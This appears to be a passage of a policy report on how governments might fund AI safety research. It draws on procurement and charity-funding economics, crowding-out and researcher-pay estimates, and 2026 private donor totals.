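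The assumption of limited capacity is plausible for specialist safety groups, because experienced researchers are scarce, but less plausible for a consultancy with thousands of staff. The Japanese result also requires plenty of bidders both inside and outside the favoured group. If a government reserved a contract on biological risks for young groups and only one of them could do the work, it would in effect be making a direct award.

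Set-asides therefore look best when a single strong firm deters the others, when large firms have other contracts to compete for, or when the government needs a single purchase to produce a new supplier. Otherwise, the timber study supports a modest subsidy. A rule that bars a developer from testing its own model differs from a set-aside because it excludes a bidder for a conflict of interest, whatever its size or age.

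### What a first contract does for a young firm

A higher price may be worth paying if the contract makes a young firm more capable in the long run. The best evidence comes from *Do Temporary Demand Shocks Have Long-Term Effects for Startups?* (Hvide, Meling and Ramadorai, 2023), which compared start-ups that won an auction run by Norway's public roads authority with start-ups that narrowly lost one. The winners had about 20% higher sales and employment several years after the work had ended, and were more profitable, while mature firms saw no lasting gains from winning.

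In a summary, Hvide and Meling explain that the data covered more than 10,000 auctions and that they concentrated on those the authority decided on price alone. Officials could not favour promising firms in these auctions, so a narrow loss was partly a matter of luck. The average contract lasted about a year and made up a quarter of the winning start-up's annual sales. Hvide and colleagues think the winners probably learned by doing the work.

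This is stronger evidence for favouring young firms than the American or Japanese auctions provide, since preferences there depended on firm size. When a preference moves a contract from a mature firm to a start-up, the start-up gets a lasting benefit and the mature firm loses only the contract. There may be no overall gain if the contract would otherwise have gone to another start-up.

Still, the gain may not cover the cost. Hvide and colleagues estimate that about half of a contract's value carries over into start-ups' long-term sales. If this means that each contract dollar adds 50 cents to yearly sales, and a tenth of that is profit, the start-up gains 5 cents a year. It would then take more than five years to make up for the 27 cents that Marion estimated California lost on each extra dollar that went to small firms. The comparison is crude because it combines estimates from two countries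 and ignores any sales the start-up took from rivals. For a safety group, the benefit would also have to include better research, and sales are a poor measure of that.

*Procuring Firm Growth* (Ferraz, Finan and Szerman, 2015) uses data from Brazilian online auctions that ended at a random moment, so chance helped to decide which of several close bidders won. Winning at least one contract in a quarter raised a firm's growth in that quarter by 2.2 percentage points, and the effect outlasted the contract. Winners also later won more public contracts and entered new markets.

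About 93% of the new employees in Brazil had been unemployed or working in the informal economy. Few people who can design a test for dangerous capabilities are unemployed, so a safety group that grows after winning a contract is much more likely to hire from other employers. The type of contract may matter too. The US Air Force's narrowly specified research awards, described above, did little for winners except possibly help them win more such awards.

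### Faster payment

The nearest evidence on upfront payment comes from QuickPay, a 2011 reform under which the US federal government began paying small contractors within about 15 days instead of 30. *The Employment Effects of Faster Payment* (Barrot and Nanda, 2020) found that employment at these firms grew faster as a result. The government was not buying more from them, so the firms must have been short of cash before the reform.

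However, other firms in the same areas employed fewer people than they otherwise would have. The overall effect on employment was still positive, but it was close to zero where workers were scarce. AI safety researchers are also scarce, so faster payment might mainly help a small group outbid other groups for them. It could still be worthwhile if it let a good group bid for a contract it could not otherwise afford to start.

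Paying sooner also costs the government little. A group that earns £1.2 million a year from government contracts would have about £50,000 more cash on hand if it were paid 15 days sooner. If the government borrows at 4%, this costs it about £2,000 a year in interest. A 10% preference on a £1 million contract could cost more than 50 times as much. QuickPay also avoided the main risk of paying in advance, because it applied to work that contractors had already delivered.

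### Where AI safety differs

The timber and road auctions usually had four or five bidders, and the Japanese auctions had about eight. Some safety contracts have far fewer. When the Forest Service excluded large firms, other small firms were ready to replace them. An agency that lets only small organisations bid on a contract to test virology skills cannot expect two more qualified groups to appear before the deadline. The 30% loss that Athey and colleagues calculated for a set-aside without new bidders may therefore be more relevant to AI safety than their main estimate of 5%, although timber sales are too different for either figure to serve as a forecast.

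Buyers of roads and timber can also see roughly what they are getting. An engineer can measure the thickness of a road surface, but a weak safety evaluation may look just like a good one. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in one of every hundred attempts. A tester who makes 50 attempts has about a 40% chance of seeing it, and one who makes 300 has a 95% chance. If neither sees it, both report that they found no danger. An auction decided on price would favour the tester who made fewer attempts.

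So quality has to count for a good deal. Suppose, for example, that a model has a 5% chance of having a dangerous capability, which will cause £100 million of harm if nobody finds it. A young group would find it 80% of the time and a consultancy 60% of the time. Hiring the young group instead of the consultancy then prevents an additional £1 million of harm on average (5% × 20% × £100 million). If the consultancy bids £1 million, the ministry should be willing to pay the young group up to £2 million.

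The AI Security Institute gave quality 70 points and price 20 in its 2025 contract for testing models. If its assessors scored quality in proportion to the chance of finding the danger, the young group would get 56 points and the consultancy 42. If the two bidders also tied on social value, the young group could bid up to about £3.3 million and still win under the common method of scoring price described earlier. That is too much for this test, but would be about right if a missed danger would cause £230 million of harm. If the harm would be only £10 million, the better test would be worth just £100,000 more, and price should count for much more. The same weights therefore can't suit both routine checks and tests for catastrophic risks.

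A bid preference has little effect when quality counts for this much. In the earlier example, with bids of £1.05 million and £1 million, a 10% discount would turn the young group's deficit of about 1 point on price into a lead of about 1 point, but a 3-point difference in quality would outweigh that. Much of what economists have learned about bid preferences therefore applies only to contracts that governments award mainly on price, and few AI safety contracts are likely to be of that kind.

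Giving quality a high weight is useful only if assessors can recognise it. They do not know how often each bidder would find a danger, so they judge written proposals, and a consultancy with professional bid writers may score better. A ministry could instead give each shortlisted bidder a model with a dangerous behaviour planted in it and pay for a week's work to find it. Paying three bidders £15,000 each would cost £45,000. The test would let a group without past contracts show what it can do, and the payment would cover some of the cost of bidding. The ministry would have to plant a different behaviour each time, or bidders would learn what to look for.

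## Studies of displaced funding and researchers' pay

The accounting rule for what a public pound buys uses two numbers. The first, c, is the private funding that a field loses for each public pound, and the second, e, is how much the supply of researchers responds to their pay. Economists have estimated both in other fields. Companies that receive research subsidies seem, on average, to keep spending about as much of their own money as before. Estimates for charities range from a loss of donations worth most of the grant to a modest gain. American evidence suggests that a good part of any extra research spending goes to higher pay for scientists and engineers who already have jobs.

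### Subsidies to companies

David, Hall and Toole (1999), in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, reviewed 35 years of statistical work on whether public research money replaces companies' own. It did in 11 of the 33 results they collected. Replacement was much more common in studies of individual firms and laboratories (9 of 19) than in studies of whole industries or countries (2 of 14). David and colleagues did not think this count settled the question, because the studies covered different decades, countries and kinds of funding.

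Some of the disagreement comes from what the studies compare. When a technology becomes promising, companies and governments both spend more on it. A study that compares aerospace with furniture will find a lot of public and private research in aerospace and little of either in furniture, even if public and private spending don't affect each other. Comparing firms within one industry removes some of this bias. Rising pay across an industry can also inflate companies' research budgets.

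The effect on private spending also depends on the kind of award. A firm with a government research contract may expect to sell the finished product to the same buyer, and spend its own money to prepare. But a firm that wants those sales might have paid for the research without the contract, in which case public money replaces private money. Military contracts made up a large share of American public funding for research in industry. Replacement appeared in 9 of the 21 American results, compared with 2 of the 12 from elsewhere.

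David and colleagues describe three cases for grants. A firm that cannot raise more money spends the whole grant on extra research, so c is zero. A firm that can raise money, but at a rising cost, uses part of the grant to avoid its most expensive borrowing, so its research grows by less than the grant. If the award reassures investors and makes capital cheaper, research can grow by more than the grant.

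Dimos and Pugh (2016) later reviewed many more studies of individual firms in *The effectiveness of R&D subsidies*. They combined 52 studies, all published since 2000, and corrected for journals' tendency to publish striking results. They rejected the idea that subsidies crowd out private research, but found no sign that subsidies add much private spending either. This suggests that c is about zero for the average subsidised company. Wallsten's estimate that grants to small American firms displace private research dollar for dollar now looks extreme.

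Governments may give research money to industries that are about to grow anyway, which makes subsidies look more effective than they are, or to declining ones, which makes subsidies look less effective. To address this bias, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, used defence spending, which depends more on wars and politics than on an industry's commercial prospects. When a country's military research budget grows, as many did after 2001, the industries that usually do military research get more money whether or not they are promising. Moretti and colleagues estimated how private research responds to these predictable changes, using data on industries in many rich countries and on firms in France.

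Moretti and colleagues found that 10% more government-funded research in an industry or firm leads to 5% to 6% more privately funded research there. The increase was 4.3% in the 2019 draft, according to ITIF (2019), an American technology policy think tank. Private research in the same industry also rose in other countries, so a study of one country would miss part of the effect.

Converting these percentages into a value for c requires knowing the initial level of private spending. Suppose a government spends £10 million on research in an industry and companies spend £30 million. A 10% rise in public spending is £1 million, and a 5% rise in private spending is £1.5 million, so c is −1.5. If companies spend only £5 million, a 5% rise is £250,000, so c is −0.25.

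Defence is also an unusually favourable case, because a company that develops a better radar with public money has a likely customer in its own government, and so a reason to invest more. A safety group that publishes a free test for deception has no such customer. Still, Moretti and colleagues found that the extra private research raised productivity, so companies can't have spent all the new money on paying the same people more.

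### Grants to American charities

Charities resemble many safety groups more closely than defence companies do. Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, studied the tax returns of 8,062 American charities from 1985 to 2002. The charities worked on housing, food, employment, crime and other social problems, and none was chosen for doing research.

A hurricane that leaves people homeless will increase both donations and government grants to charities. Such events could explain why a simple comparison suggested that donations rose slightly when a charity's grants did. Andreoni and Payne therefore looked at changes in grants that they could predict from the seniority of a state's members of Congress. Seniority affects where federal money goes, but should have little direct effect on what people give to a food bank.

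With this method, an extra $1,000 in grants reduced donations by $757. Donations fell because the charities spent about $141 less on fundraising, not because donors reacted to the grant itself. Each dollar of fundraising had been bringing in $5.64, so this cut alone would explain a fall of about $800. At a given level of fundraising, donors gave about $40 more. After counting the $141 saved, a charity lost about $615 for each $1,000 it received, which left about $385 more for its services.

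These figures are quite uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in donations runs from about $180 to $1,340, and congressional seniority was a fairly weak predictor of grants. The estimate fell to $548 when Andreoni and Payne left out charities concerned with crime and the law, and rose to $1,262 when they included environmental ones.

If charities lose donations because they stop asking, a government could require them to match part of a grant with new private donations, as Andreoni and Payne suggest. In a small safety group, fundraising mostly takes the director's time. A director who used to spend a day a week writing to foundations may well stop once a ministry pays the salaries. A matching rule would discourage that, but it would also leave the director with a day less for research each week. If the money raised would otherwise have gone from a foundation to another safety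 group, the field gains nothing from the fundraising.

### Lottery grants to British charities

A British study found much less displacement. Andreoni, Payne and Smith (2014), in *Do grants to charities crowd out other income?*, followed the charities behind 5,071 applications to a National Lottery programme between 2002 and 2006. About 61% of applications succeeded. The typical award was about £139,000, payable over up to three years. Most applications were for a new activity, such as setting up a volunteer bureau.

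Assessors scored each application on seven criteria, but a committee made the final decision without a fixed pass mark, so a regression discontinuity study was impossible. Andreoni and colleagues instead compared how incomes changed after the decision for successful and unsuccessful applicants, whose incomes had previously been growing at similar rates. They repeated the analysis for close decisions, in which a charity's score fell in a range where the same committee had accepted some applications and rejected others.

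Winning a grant raised a charity's total income, including the grant, by just over 20% on average. The increase was about 50% for charities with annual incomes of £10,000 to £100,000 and about 20% for those between £100,000 and £1 million. It persisted into the fourth year after the award, at least two years after the last payment was due. Charities that won grants were also about 27% less likely in any given period to stop filing accounts, after adjusting for their size and type of project. Andreoni and colleagues treat this last result as suggestive evidence that grants help charities survive.

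The table shows how much a charity's total income rose for each pound of grant. If the figure is £1, the charity's other income did not change.

| Comparison | Charity's yearly income | Over three years | Over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | £10,000 to £100,000 | £0.88 | £1.00 |
| All applicants | £100,000 to £1 million | £0.93 | £1.64 |
| Close decisions | £10,000 to £100,000 | £0.87 | £0.97 |
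| Close decisions | £100,000 to £1 million | £0.48 | £1.11 |

For the smaller charities, the results are consistent with no displacement. For those above £100,000, the results vary with the comparison and the period. In close decisions, they lost other income worth about half the grant over three years, but had made it up by the end of the fifth. Among all applicants, they gained 64p of other income per pound of grant over five years. The five-year estimate for close decisions has a margin of error of about 90p either way, so it is consistent with either serious crowding out or a large gain.

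Andreoni and colleagues found no clear effect of grants on income for charities with incomes above £1 million. The biggest charities in the study had a median income of nearly £27 million, and a £140,000 grant is about 0.5% of that. Even if every pound were additional, normal changes in income would hide such a small effect. The result therefore doesn't show that large charities waste grants or lose other funding because of them.

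In the same study, charities less than ten years old seemed to gain more from a grant than older ones, but size mattered more than age. As with the American energy grants, age may matter partly because young organisations tend to have little money.

The British and American results may differ partly because the studies covered different kinds of charities and measured different kinds of income. The charities in the American study averaged about $905,000 in grants and $787,000 in donations a year, so many were large by the standards of the lottery study, and they often relied on continuing public support. A charity that gets a grant for something new has less reason to stop raising money for its existing work. The American study also measured donations, whereas the British one measured total income, which includes money from other funders.

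Neither study quite measures c, because each follows the income of individual charities. If a foundation moves £50,000 from a charity that won a grant to one that lost, the gap between their incomes narrows by £100,000 although the sector has lost nothing, so comparing the two would overstate displacement. The comparison would understate it if the winner attracted donors who would otherwise have supported the loser.

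The type of donor is a further difficulty. Andreoni and colleagues cite evidence that a government grant reduces a charity's income from other foundations. One explanation is that foundations already know the charities well, so an official award tells them little about quality. Specialist AI safety funders are more like these foundations than like members of the public who answer a food bank's letter. A small safety group with one or two foundation donors could therefore lose more private money than a small British charity did.

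### The effect on pay

In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) used American survey data to show that researchers' pay rose significantly with government research spending, especially in defence-related occupations such as physics and aeronautical engineering. The column *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* points out that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defence, did not get the same rises. This makes it less likely that a general boom in technical pay explains the result.

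Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30% to 50% too high because they count higher pay as more research. He also noted that companies without government money have to match the higher salaries. For example, when the government hires electrical engineers, a computer manufacturer without government funding pays more for its own engineers and may employ fewer of them.

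Goolsbee's figures give a rough value for e. If an estimate is 50% too high, only £1 of every £1.50 in measured spending bought research, and the other third went on higher prices. If all the spending is on pay, that implies an e of 2, and an estimate 30% too high implies about 3.3. But research budgets also cover equipment and materials. If pay makes up only half of the extra spending and other prices stay the same, the same figures imply an e between 0.5 and 1.2. This range is closer to Goolsbee's description of the supply of researchers as "quite inelastic".

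More recently, the American energy grants raised employment by 19% and average wages by 11%, a ratio of about 1.7. That is probably too high for a whole field, because a firm can hire from its rivals without adding anyone to the field. But some of the wage increase may have paid for better-qualified people, which would make the ratio too low.

### When the growth stops

The budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, nearly doubled from $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, according to The Wilson Quarterly (2009). It grew by about 14% a year. The budget then stayed almost flat. After inflation, the NIH spent 6.6% less in 2007 than in 2004, according to *Be Careful What You Wish For* in Issues in Science and Technology.

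Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, used this episode to warn against another rapid doubling. The rise and the slowdown caused serious problems in the market for researchers. Much of the harm fell on people who had trained during the boom, because they needed new jobs to be created, while established scientists mostly needed to keep the jobs they had.

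The mechanism resembles what economists call an accelerator, in which investment depends on how fast demand is growing. In a field with 1,000 researchers, of whom 50 leave each year, employers hire 150 people annually while funding grows by 10% a year at constant pay, 50 to replace leavers and 100 to expand. If the budget then stays level, they hire only 50, and if it falls by 5%, they hire nobody. Even with a level budget, recruitment falls by two thirds while students who started a doctorate during the boom are still entering the job market.

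Some evidence suggests that companies also react more strongly to cuts in government funding than to increases. David and colleagues describe a 1984 study by Mansfield and Switzer, who interviewed executives at 25 firms about energy research. An extra dollar of federal money led the firms to add six cents of their own over two years. When the government withdrew a dollar, they cut their own spending by 25 cents over two years and by another 19 cents in the third. If safety funders behaved this way, a government that gave £10 million and later withdrew it would leave the field with less private money than it started with. Interviews with 25 firms are weak evidence for that, but the risk is a good reason to prefer a modest programme that lasts.

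Freeman and Van Reenen recommend favouring young researchers for awards over equally competent older ones. A project trains the person who does it as well as producing knowledge, and someone with 30 years of work ahead will use that training for longer than someone with ten.

This argument supports funding young people, and it supports funding young organisations only if they employ more of them. A two-year-old non-profit may consist of senior researchers who left a developer or a government institute, while a centuries-old university has many doctoral students. A funder persuaded by the argument could pay for junior posts at any organisation, old or new. It would also have to keep paying long enough for the people it trained to find work.

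### Plausible values for the accounting rule

Companies' spending on research can rise even as they do less of it, because public funding can push up researchers' pay. Suppose firms employ 300 safety researchers at £100,000 each, and new public funding raises pay by 10%. If the firms cut their teams to 285 people, their wage bill still rises from £30 million to £31.35 million. This 4.5% rise in private spending would look like crowding in, although the firms would be doing 5% less research.

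This helps to explain why studies of whole industries so rarely find displacement. Studies that compare winners with losers have a different limitation: they can't detect the rise in pay, because both groups hire in the same market and both face it. A grant can therefore look fully additional for the group that won it and still make research more expensive for everyone else.

The review of company studies and the results for small British charities both suggest that c is near zero. The results for American charities suggest about 0.75 for donations, or about 0.6 after counting what the charities saved on fundraising. Crowding in, which makes c negative, is also possible, as in the defence study. A c of 0.3 is a reasonable working figure for a young safety group that has some donors, but it depends on a judgement about how AI safety compares with these cases, and anything from −0.25 to 0.75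 would be defensible.

There is less evidence on e. Goolsbee's results suggest a value between 0.5 and about 3, depending on the share of a research budget spent on pay. They concern American scientists and engineers in general, so they are only a rough guide to AI safety. The table shows how many pence of research, valued at the old rate of pay, a public pound buys under different assumptions.

| Change in private funding per public pound | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 2 |
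|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by 25p (c = −0.25) | 42p | 63p | 83p |
| No change (c = 0) | 33p | 50p | 67p |
| Falls by 30p (c = 0.3) | 23p | 35p | 47p |
| Falls by 75p (c = 0.75) | 8p | 13p | 17p |

The highest figure is ten times the lowest, so a ministry that quotes a single number for what its grants achieve greatly overstates what is known. The table is still useful for some decisions. A project worth five times its cost, like the one in the earlier example, justifies the spending if each pound buys at least 20p of research, as it does in every row except the bottom one. For research this valuable, officials should worry most about funding work that donors would have paid for, or a group that will stop raising money once the grant arrives.

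If a young group and an old one recruit from the same pool of researchers, a grant to either raises pay by about the same amount, so e affects the case for public funding but not the choice between them. A difference in c could justify favouring one. The lottery study gives some reason to expect a low c for small charities, but it could not measure c for large ones, and it found that size mattered more than age. An official could learn more from a group's accounts and list of pending applications than from its founding year.

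## Money, researchers and computing power in AI safety

Private donors expect to give about three times as much to AI safety in 2026 as in 2025. Coefficient Giving, the largest of them, says in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. An extra million pounds of public money therefore matters less than it did two years ago, and its effect now depends more on which groups receive it and whether it can buy anything that donors can't.

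### Pledges and payments

The table uses figures from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m | Commitments, many lasting several years |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Estimate; no list of grants published |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Target since removed from its website |
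| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Upper limit, including other causes |
| Astralis Foundation | Unknown | $100m | Plan; over $60m raised by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Grants recommended in its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Expected total of its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Estimate |
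| Four smaller funders | $7m | $33m | Mixed |
| Total | $566m | $1,852m | |

The totals are rough, and some of the money may be counted twice. Dustin Moskovitz, for example, is one of Coefficient Giving's main funders and is also paying for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round. But double counting can't explain an increase this large. Most of the increase comes from donors who already supported the field. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) pointed out that AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from new donors, apart from the OpenAI Foundation.

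Coefficient Giving reports committing $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Each grant is paid out over several years. Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, will get at least $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will get $68 million over three. If the average grant lasts two and a half years, $1 billion in commitments pays for about $400 million of work a year.

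The gap between pledges and payments is widest at the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to health and "AI resilience" without giving a time frame, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In March 2026 OpenAI said the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year across four programmes. By June the Foundation was finalising about $130 million in resilience grants, which cover biological threats, cybersecurity and children's use of AI as well as model safety. By November it had not published a list of these grants. Its published grants include $50 million for 163 community non-profits, which OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes as working on local services, the arts and journalism.

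Anthropic's staff could eventually give far more. Its seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth, which Fortune (2026) put at about $3.7 billion each in January, making the pledges worth about $21 billion. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* cites an estimate that each co-founder holds 1.8% of the company. If Anthropic reached the $2 trillion valuation that Fortune (2026) reported it was seeking in August, those stakes would make the pledges worth about $200 billion. But the money is for charity in general, and nobody knows how much will go to safety research or when. A February sale of up to $6 billion in shares gave current and former employees some cash to donate sooner.

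Donors who own shares in a developer also make it harder for the groups they fund to stay independent. A group that tests Anthropic's models may hesitate to publish a finding that would hurt its largest donor if that donor owns Anthropic shares. The Astralis Foundation refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Coefficient Giving normally donates its stakes in AI companies to a malaria charity, so that it has no financial interest in the policies it supports. Public money could help an evaluator stay independent even if private money is plentiful.

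Two older sources are small by comparison. The developers' own AI Safety Fund has had just over $10 million since 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum. It announced no new grantees in the first ten months of 2026 and appears to be winding down. Schmidt Sciences gave $10 million to 27 projects in 2025. Its *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant* could provide $5 million or more per project, with preference for proposals from several laboratories working together. This favours universities with established partners over new groups.

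Venture investors also fund AI safety, but nobody has totalled the amount. Halcyon Futures offers new non-profits grants of up to $3 million and can invest $5 million or more in companies. It says the 30 organisations it helped launch have raised another $500 million, though some of them work on cybersecurity or biosecurity. Coefficient Giving expects its investments in AI and biosecurity companies to reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. Investment suits companies like Apollo Research, but groups that plan to give their work away can't use it.

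Public grants are much smaller than private donations. The £27 million Alignment Project, the £4 million Systemic Safety Grants and ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme come to £90 million, or about $120 million, over several years. That is between 6% and 7% of what private donors expect to give in 2026 alone, and some of the Alignment Project's money is itself private. The main exception is LawZero's planned C$300 million from Canada and Germany. In the United States, the new AI Forge programme offers about $1.5 million per project for one year, but only universities can lead the projects.

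### The applicants whom large donors miss

The five largest funders in the table account for $1.65 billion of the $1.85 billion expected in 2026, and none of them has a general application route for safety research. Macroscopic does not respond to most proposals, Astralis does not take unsolicited ones, and the OpenAI Foundation has no way for safety researchers to apply. Coefficient Giving finds most grantees itself, but in September it opened Project Tailwind, a call for founders of new safety organisations. The call offers from $200,000 to over $200 million.

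A founder these funders know can raise money quickly. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute founded by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. Other founders mostly depend on smaller funds, which have been unreliable. The Long-Term Future Fund used to make 100 to 200 grants a year but made 20 in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, has taken over some of this work and made 1,276 grants, averaging about $7,200 each. It decides on its smallest grants in about five days.

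The clearest sign of unmet need comes from grantmaking.ai, which gave away $1 million in a single round in 2026. It received 581 applications, and its reviewers endorsed 91. It funded 33, at an average of about $30,000, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from the round. Funding those 58 at the same average would have cost about $1.8 million, roughly a thousandth of what private donors expect to give this year. The reviewers may have been generous, and some of these projects will have found money elsewhere. A government could still easily cover a gap of this size, but the British Challenge Fund's minimum grant of £50,000 is about twice the typical grant in this round.

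Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) argues that a few big successes can justify a programme of small grants, citing the $143,000 that started Timaeus. Timaeus is a good example of what a first grant can do, but we can learn little about the average grant from one success unless we know how many other grants failed.

### How donors respond to public money

Manifund's profiles describe how funders choose projects, but none includes a rule for grantees that win public money. Foresight Institute comes closest to a test of need in *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, a call for small projects in which it asks companies to explain why they need a grant. The private funding that a public grant displaces therefore has to be inferred from what limits each donor's giving.

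Coefficient Giving is limited mainly by staff time. It expects to give more for as long as it finds opportunities worth backing, so if a ministry paid for a group that Coefficient Giving was about to fund, the money saved might not fund anything extra for some time. In that case c, the private funding lost per public pound, is close to 1, whereas it is close to 0 for a good group that Coefficient Giving's staff have not had time to assess. The choice of grantee therefore matters more than any average from other fields.

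Coefficient Giving also says it will keep turning down good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets. A public funder could ask applicants which donors have rejected them and why. A rejection would count in a group's favour if the donor lacked staff time, but not if it found the research weak.

Companies' contributions to a public fund are weak evidence of crowding in, where public funding attracts additional private money. OpenAI says its $7.5 million (£5.6 million) for the Alignment Project created no new programme and let the project fund more proposals that reviewers had already vetted. At the average award of about £450,000, the money pays for roughly 12 projects. But if, for example, OpenAI would have given outside researchers £4 million anyway, only £1.6 million of its contribution is new.

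OpenAI's non-profit was giving to outside researchers before Britain's Alignment Project began. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that in 2024 the non-profit gave $1 million to the AI Safety Fund and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley. The British scheme may have persuaded OpenAI to give more by sparing it the work of choosing projects. To show this, we would have to compare its total outside giving with what it would have given without the scheme. The state would also have to maintain its own contribution when a company joins, or the company's money would replace public funding instead of adding to it.

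### Fees from audits

A young evaluation group might also support itself by selling audits. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. California's SB 813, as first drafted, would let the state designate private bodies to certify AI systems, and AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency. AI companies have also made promises in the White House accord of September 2026 and in Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. These promises are a less dependable source of income than laws because the companies can withdraw them.

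The audit market may be small. If five developers each paid $2 million a year, it would be worth $10 million, about 0.5 per cent of what donors expect to give in 2026. But audit fees come in every year, and each audit gives a young group a completed contract to show public buyers. Accountancy and security firms will want the work too. If the rules for approving auditors require years of experience or very high insurance, young groups will face the same barrier as in public tenders. Sensible approval rules would probably help these groups more than a discount on government contracts, and could make a preference for evaluation groups unnecessary.

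Audits pay for a narrow range of work, though. A company might pay someone to check its safety procedures and repeat its tests, but it has little reason to pay for alignment theory or for the subjects that Delaney and colleagues found neglected at AI companies, such as model organisms. These subjects will still need grants. Some researchers may even leave them for audit firms, where a good evaluator will be able to earn reliable fees.

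Audit fees can also weaken auditors' independence, because a developer can replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one. One solution is for developers to pay into a common fund that a regulator uses to hire auditors. Donors can also pay for inspections directly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections in which AI developers examine one another under independent supervision.

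Trout suggests a third payer, the developer's insurer. An insurer wants a strict audit because it pays the claims that result from flaws the audit misses. If a hidden flaw has a 1% chance of leading to a £500 million claim, finding and fixing it is worth up to £5 million to the insurer. The insurer can also charge a careless developer more, refuse to cover it, or fund safety research. But an insured developer has less to lose from an accident and may take less care, which economists call moral hazard. Insurance therefore reduces harm only if the insurer's checks more than offset this.

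Critics of the idea have found insurers that charged too little in order to win customers, or whose checks were only a formality. Trout's answer is compulsory cover for catastrophes, ideally from a single specialised insurer owned by the developers it covers. It would have no rivals to undercut it, and although it would belong to the companies it inspects, each would have a financial reason to stop the others from taking risks. It could be a good customer for young evaluation groups, but it would have no more reason than a developer to fund much basic theory.

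### The shortage of experienced people

No public register counts AI safety researchers, so the best evidence of a shortage comes from the groups' hiring plans. Resolution and FAR.AI both plan to expand quickly and Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity, but they cannot all grow by hiring from one another.

The shortage seems worst among people who can lead a project or found an organisation. Project Tailwind is looking for founders, and Coefficient Giving thinks many people now working at AI developers could have more impact by starting their own projects. It particularly wants to hire experienced people who can set strategy and build programmes. Newcomers seem less scarce. More than 100 people applied to a small fund for research on corrigibility (whether an AI system lets people correct it or shut it down), and only eight won awards in its first round.

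Several programmes help newcomers enter the field. BlueDot offers grants of up to $200,000 to people moving into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity, and Halcyon Futures says it has supported 200 such moves. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) describes a fellowship of almost five months that provides a stipend, computing support and mentors from OpenAI, and requires no particular academic credentials. Public money could fund more grants and fellowships like these, which increase the number of junior researchers.

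Junior researchers need supervision. If 20 senior researchers can each supervise three newcomers, a programme that recruits 100 leaves 40 of them without a supervisor. A government could pay senior researchers to supervise more, but this would take time from their own research. In the short run, public money therefore adds junior researchers but mostly reallocates senior ones. Over five or ten years, some of the junior researchers become senior, provided the funding lasts that long.

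Some AI safety organisations have gained senior researchers whom others lost. In 2024 Paul Christiano left the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit he had founded, for the US AI Safety Institute. Resolution also recruited from the British institute.

People who can judge research proposals are scarce too. Coefficient Giving has about 75 staff for $1 billion in AI grants, or $13 million each. The OpenAI Foundation has named only three people on its resilience team to handle an estimated $250 million. In July it hired the head of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme. By November Schmidt Sciences had named no successor and had not announced the results of two funding calls, which were due in the summer, though there may be other reasons for the delay. A government that wants to find good groups that donors have missed needs reviewers like these, and hiring them from private funders could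 slow private grants.

Pay makes it hard for non-profits to attract experienced people from developers. Resolution pays well above the norm for non-profits and universities but won't match developers' equity. Anthropic has more than 2,500 employees, so at a valuation of $2 trillion, each 1% of the company owned by its staff is worth up to $8 million per employee on average. No grant to a young group can match that, and a government institute on civil service pay is even less able to. Coefficient Giving already encourages its grantees to budget for higher salaries, and a ministry that also funded higher salaries would add to the rise in pay discussed earlier.

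Anthropic's success could also lead some of its researchers to leave for non-profits. Someone who has sold $10 million in shares may be happy to work at a non-profit for an ordinary salary, or to found one. Fortune reports that Anthropic now asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. If many employees care more about safety than money, non-profits may have their best chance to recruit them soon after the company goes public. A government could make those moves easier with flexible fellowships, but it has little influence over when they happen.

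### Computing power and access to models

Public money can expand the supply of computing power more easily than the supply of senior researchers, and computing power may partly replace them. Resolution plans to spend heavily on AI systems that help with mathematical research. If £100,000 of computing made ten researchers 20% more productive, the group would gain the equivalent of two more researchers, whose salaries might total £200,000 a year, without hiring staff away from other organisations. The gain would be smaller if experienced people had to spend much of their time checking the AI's output.

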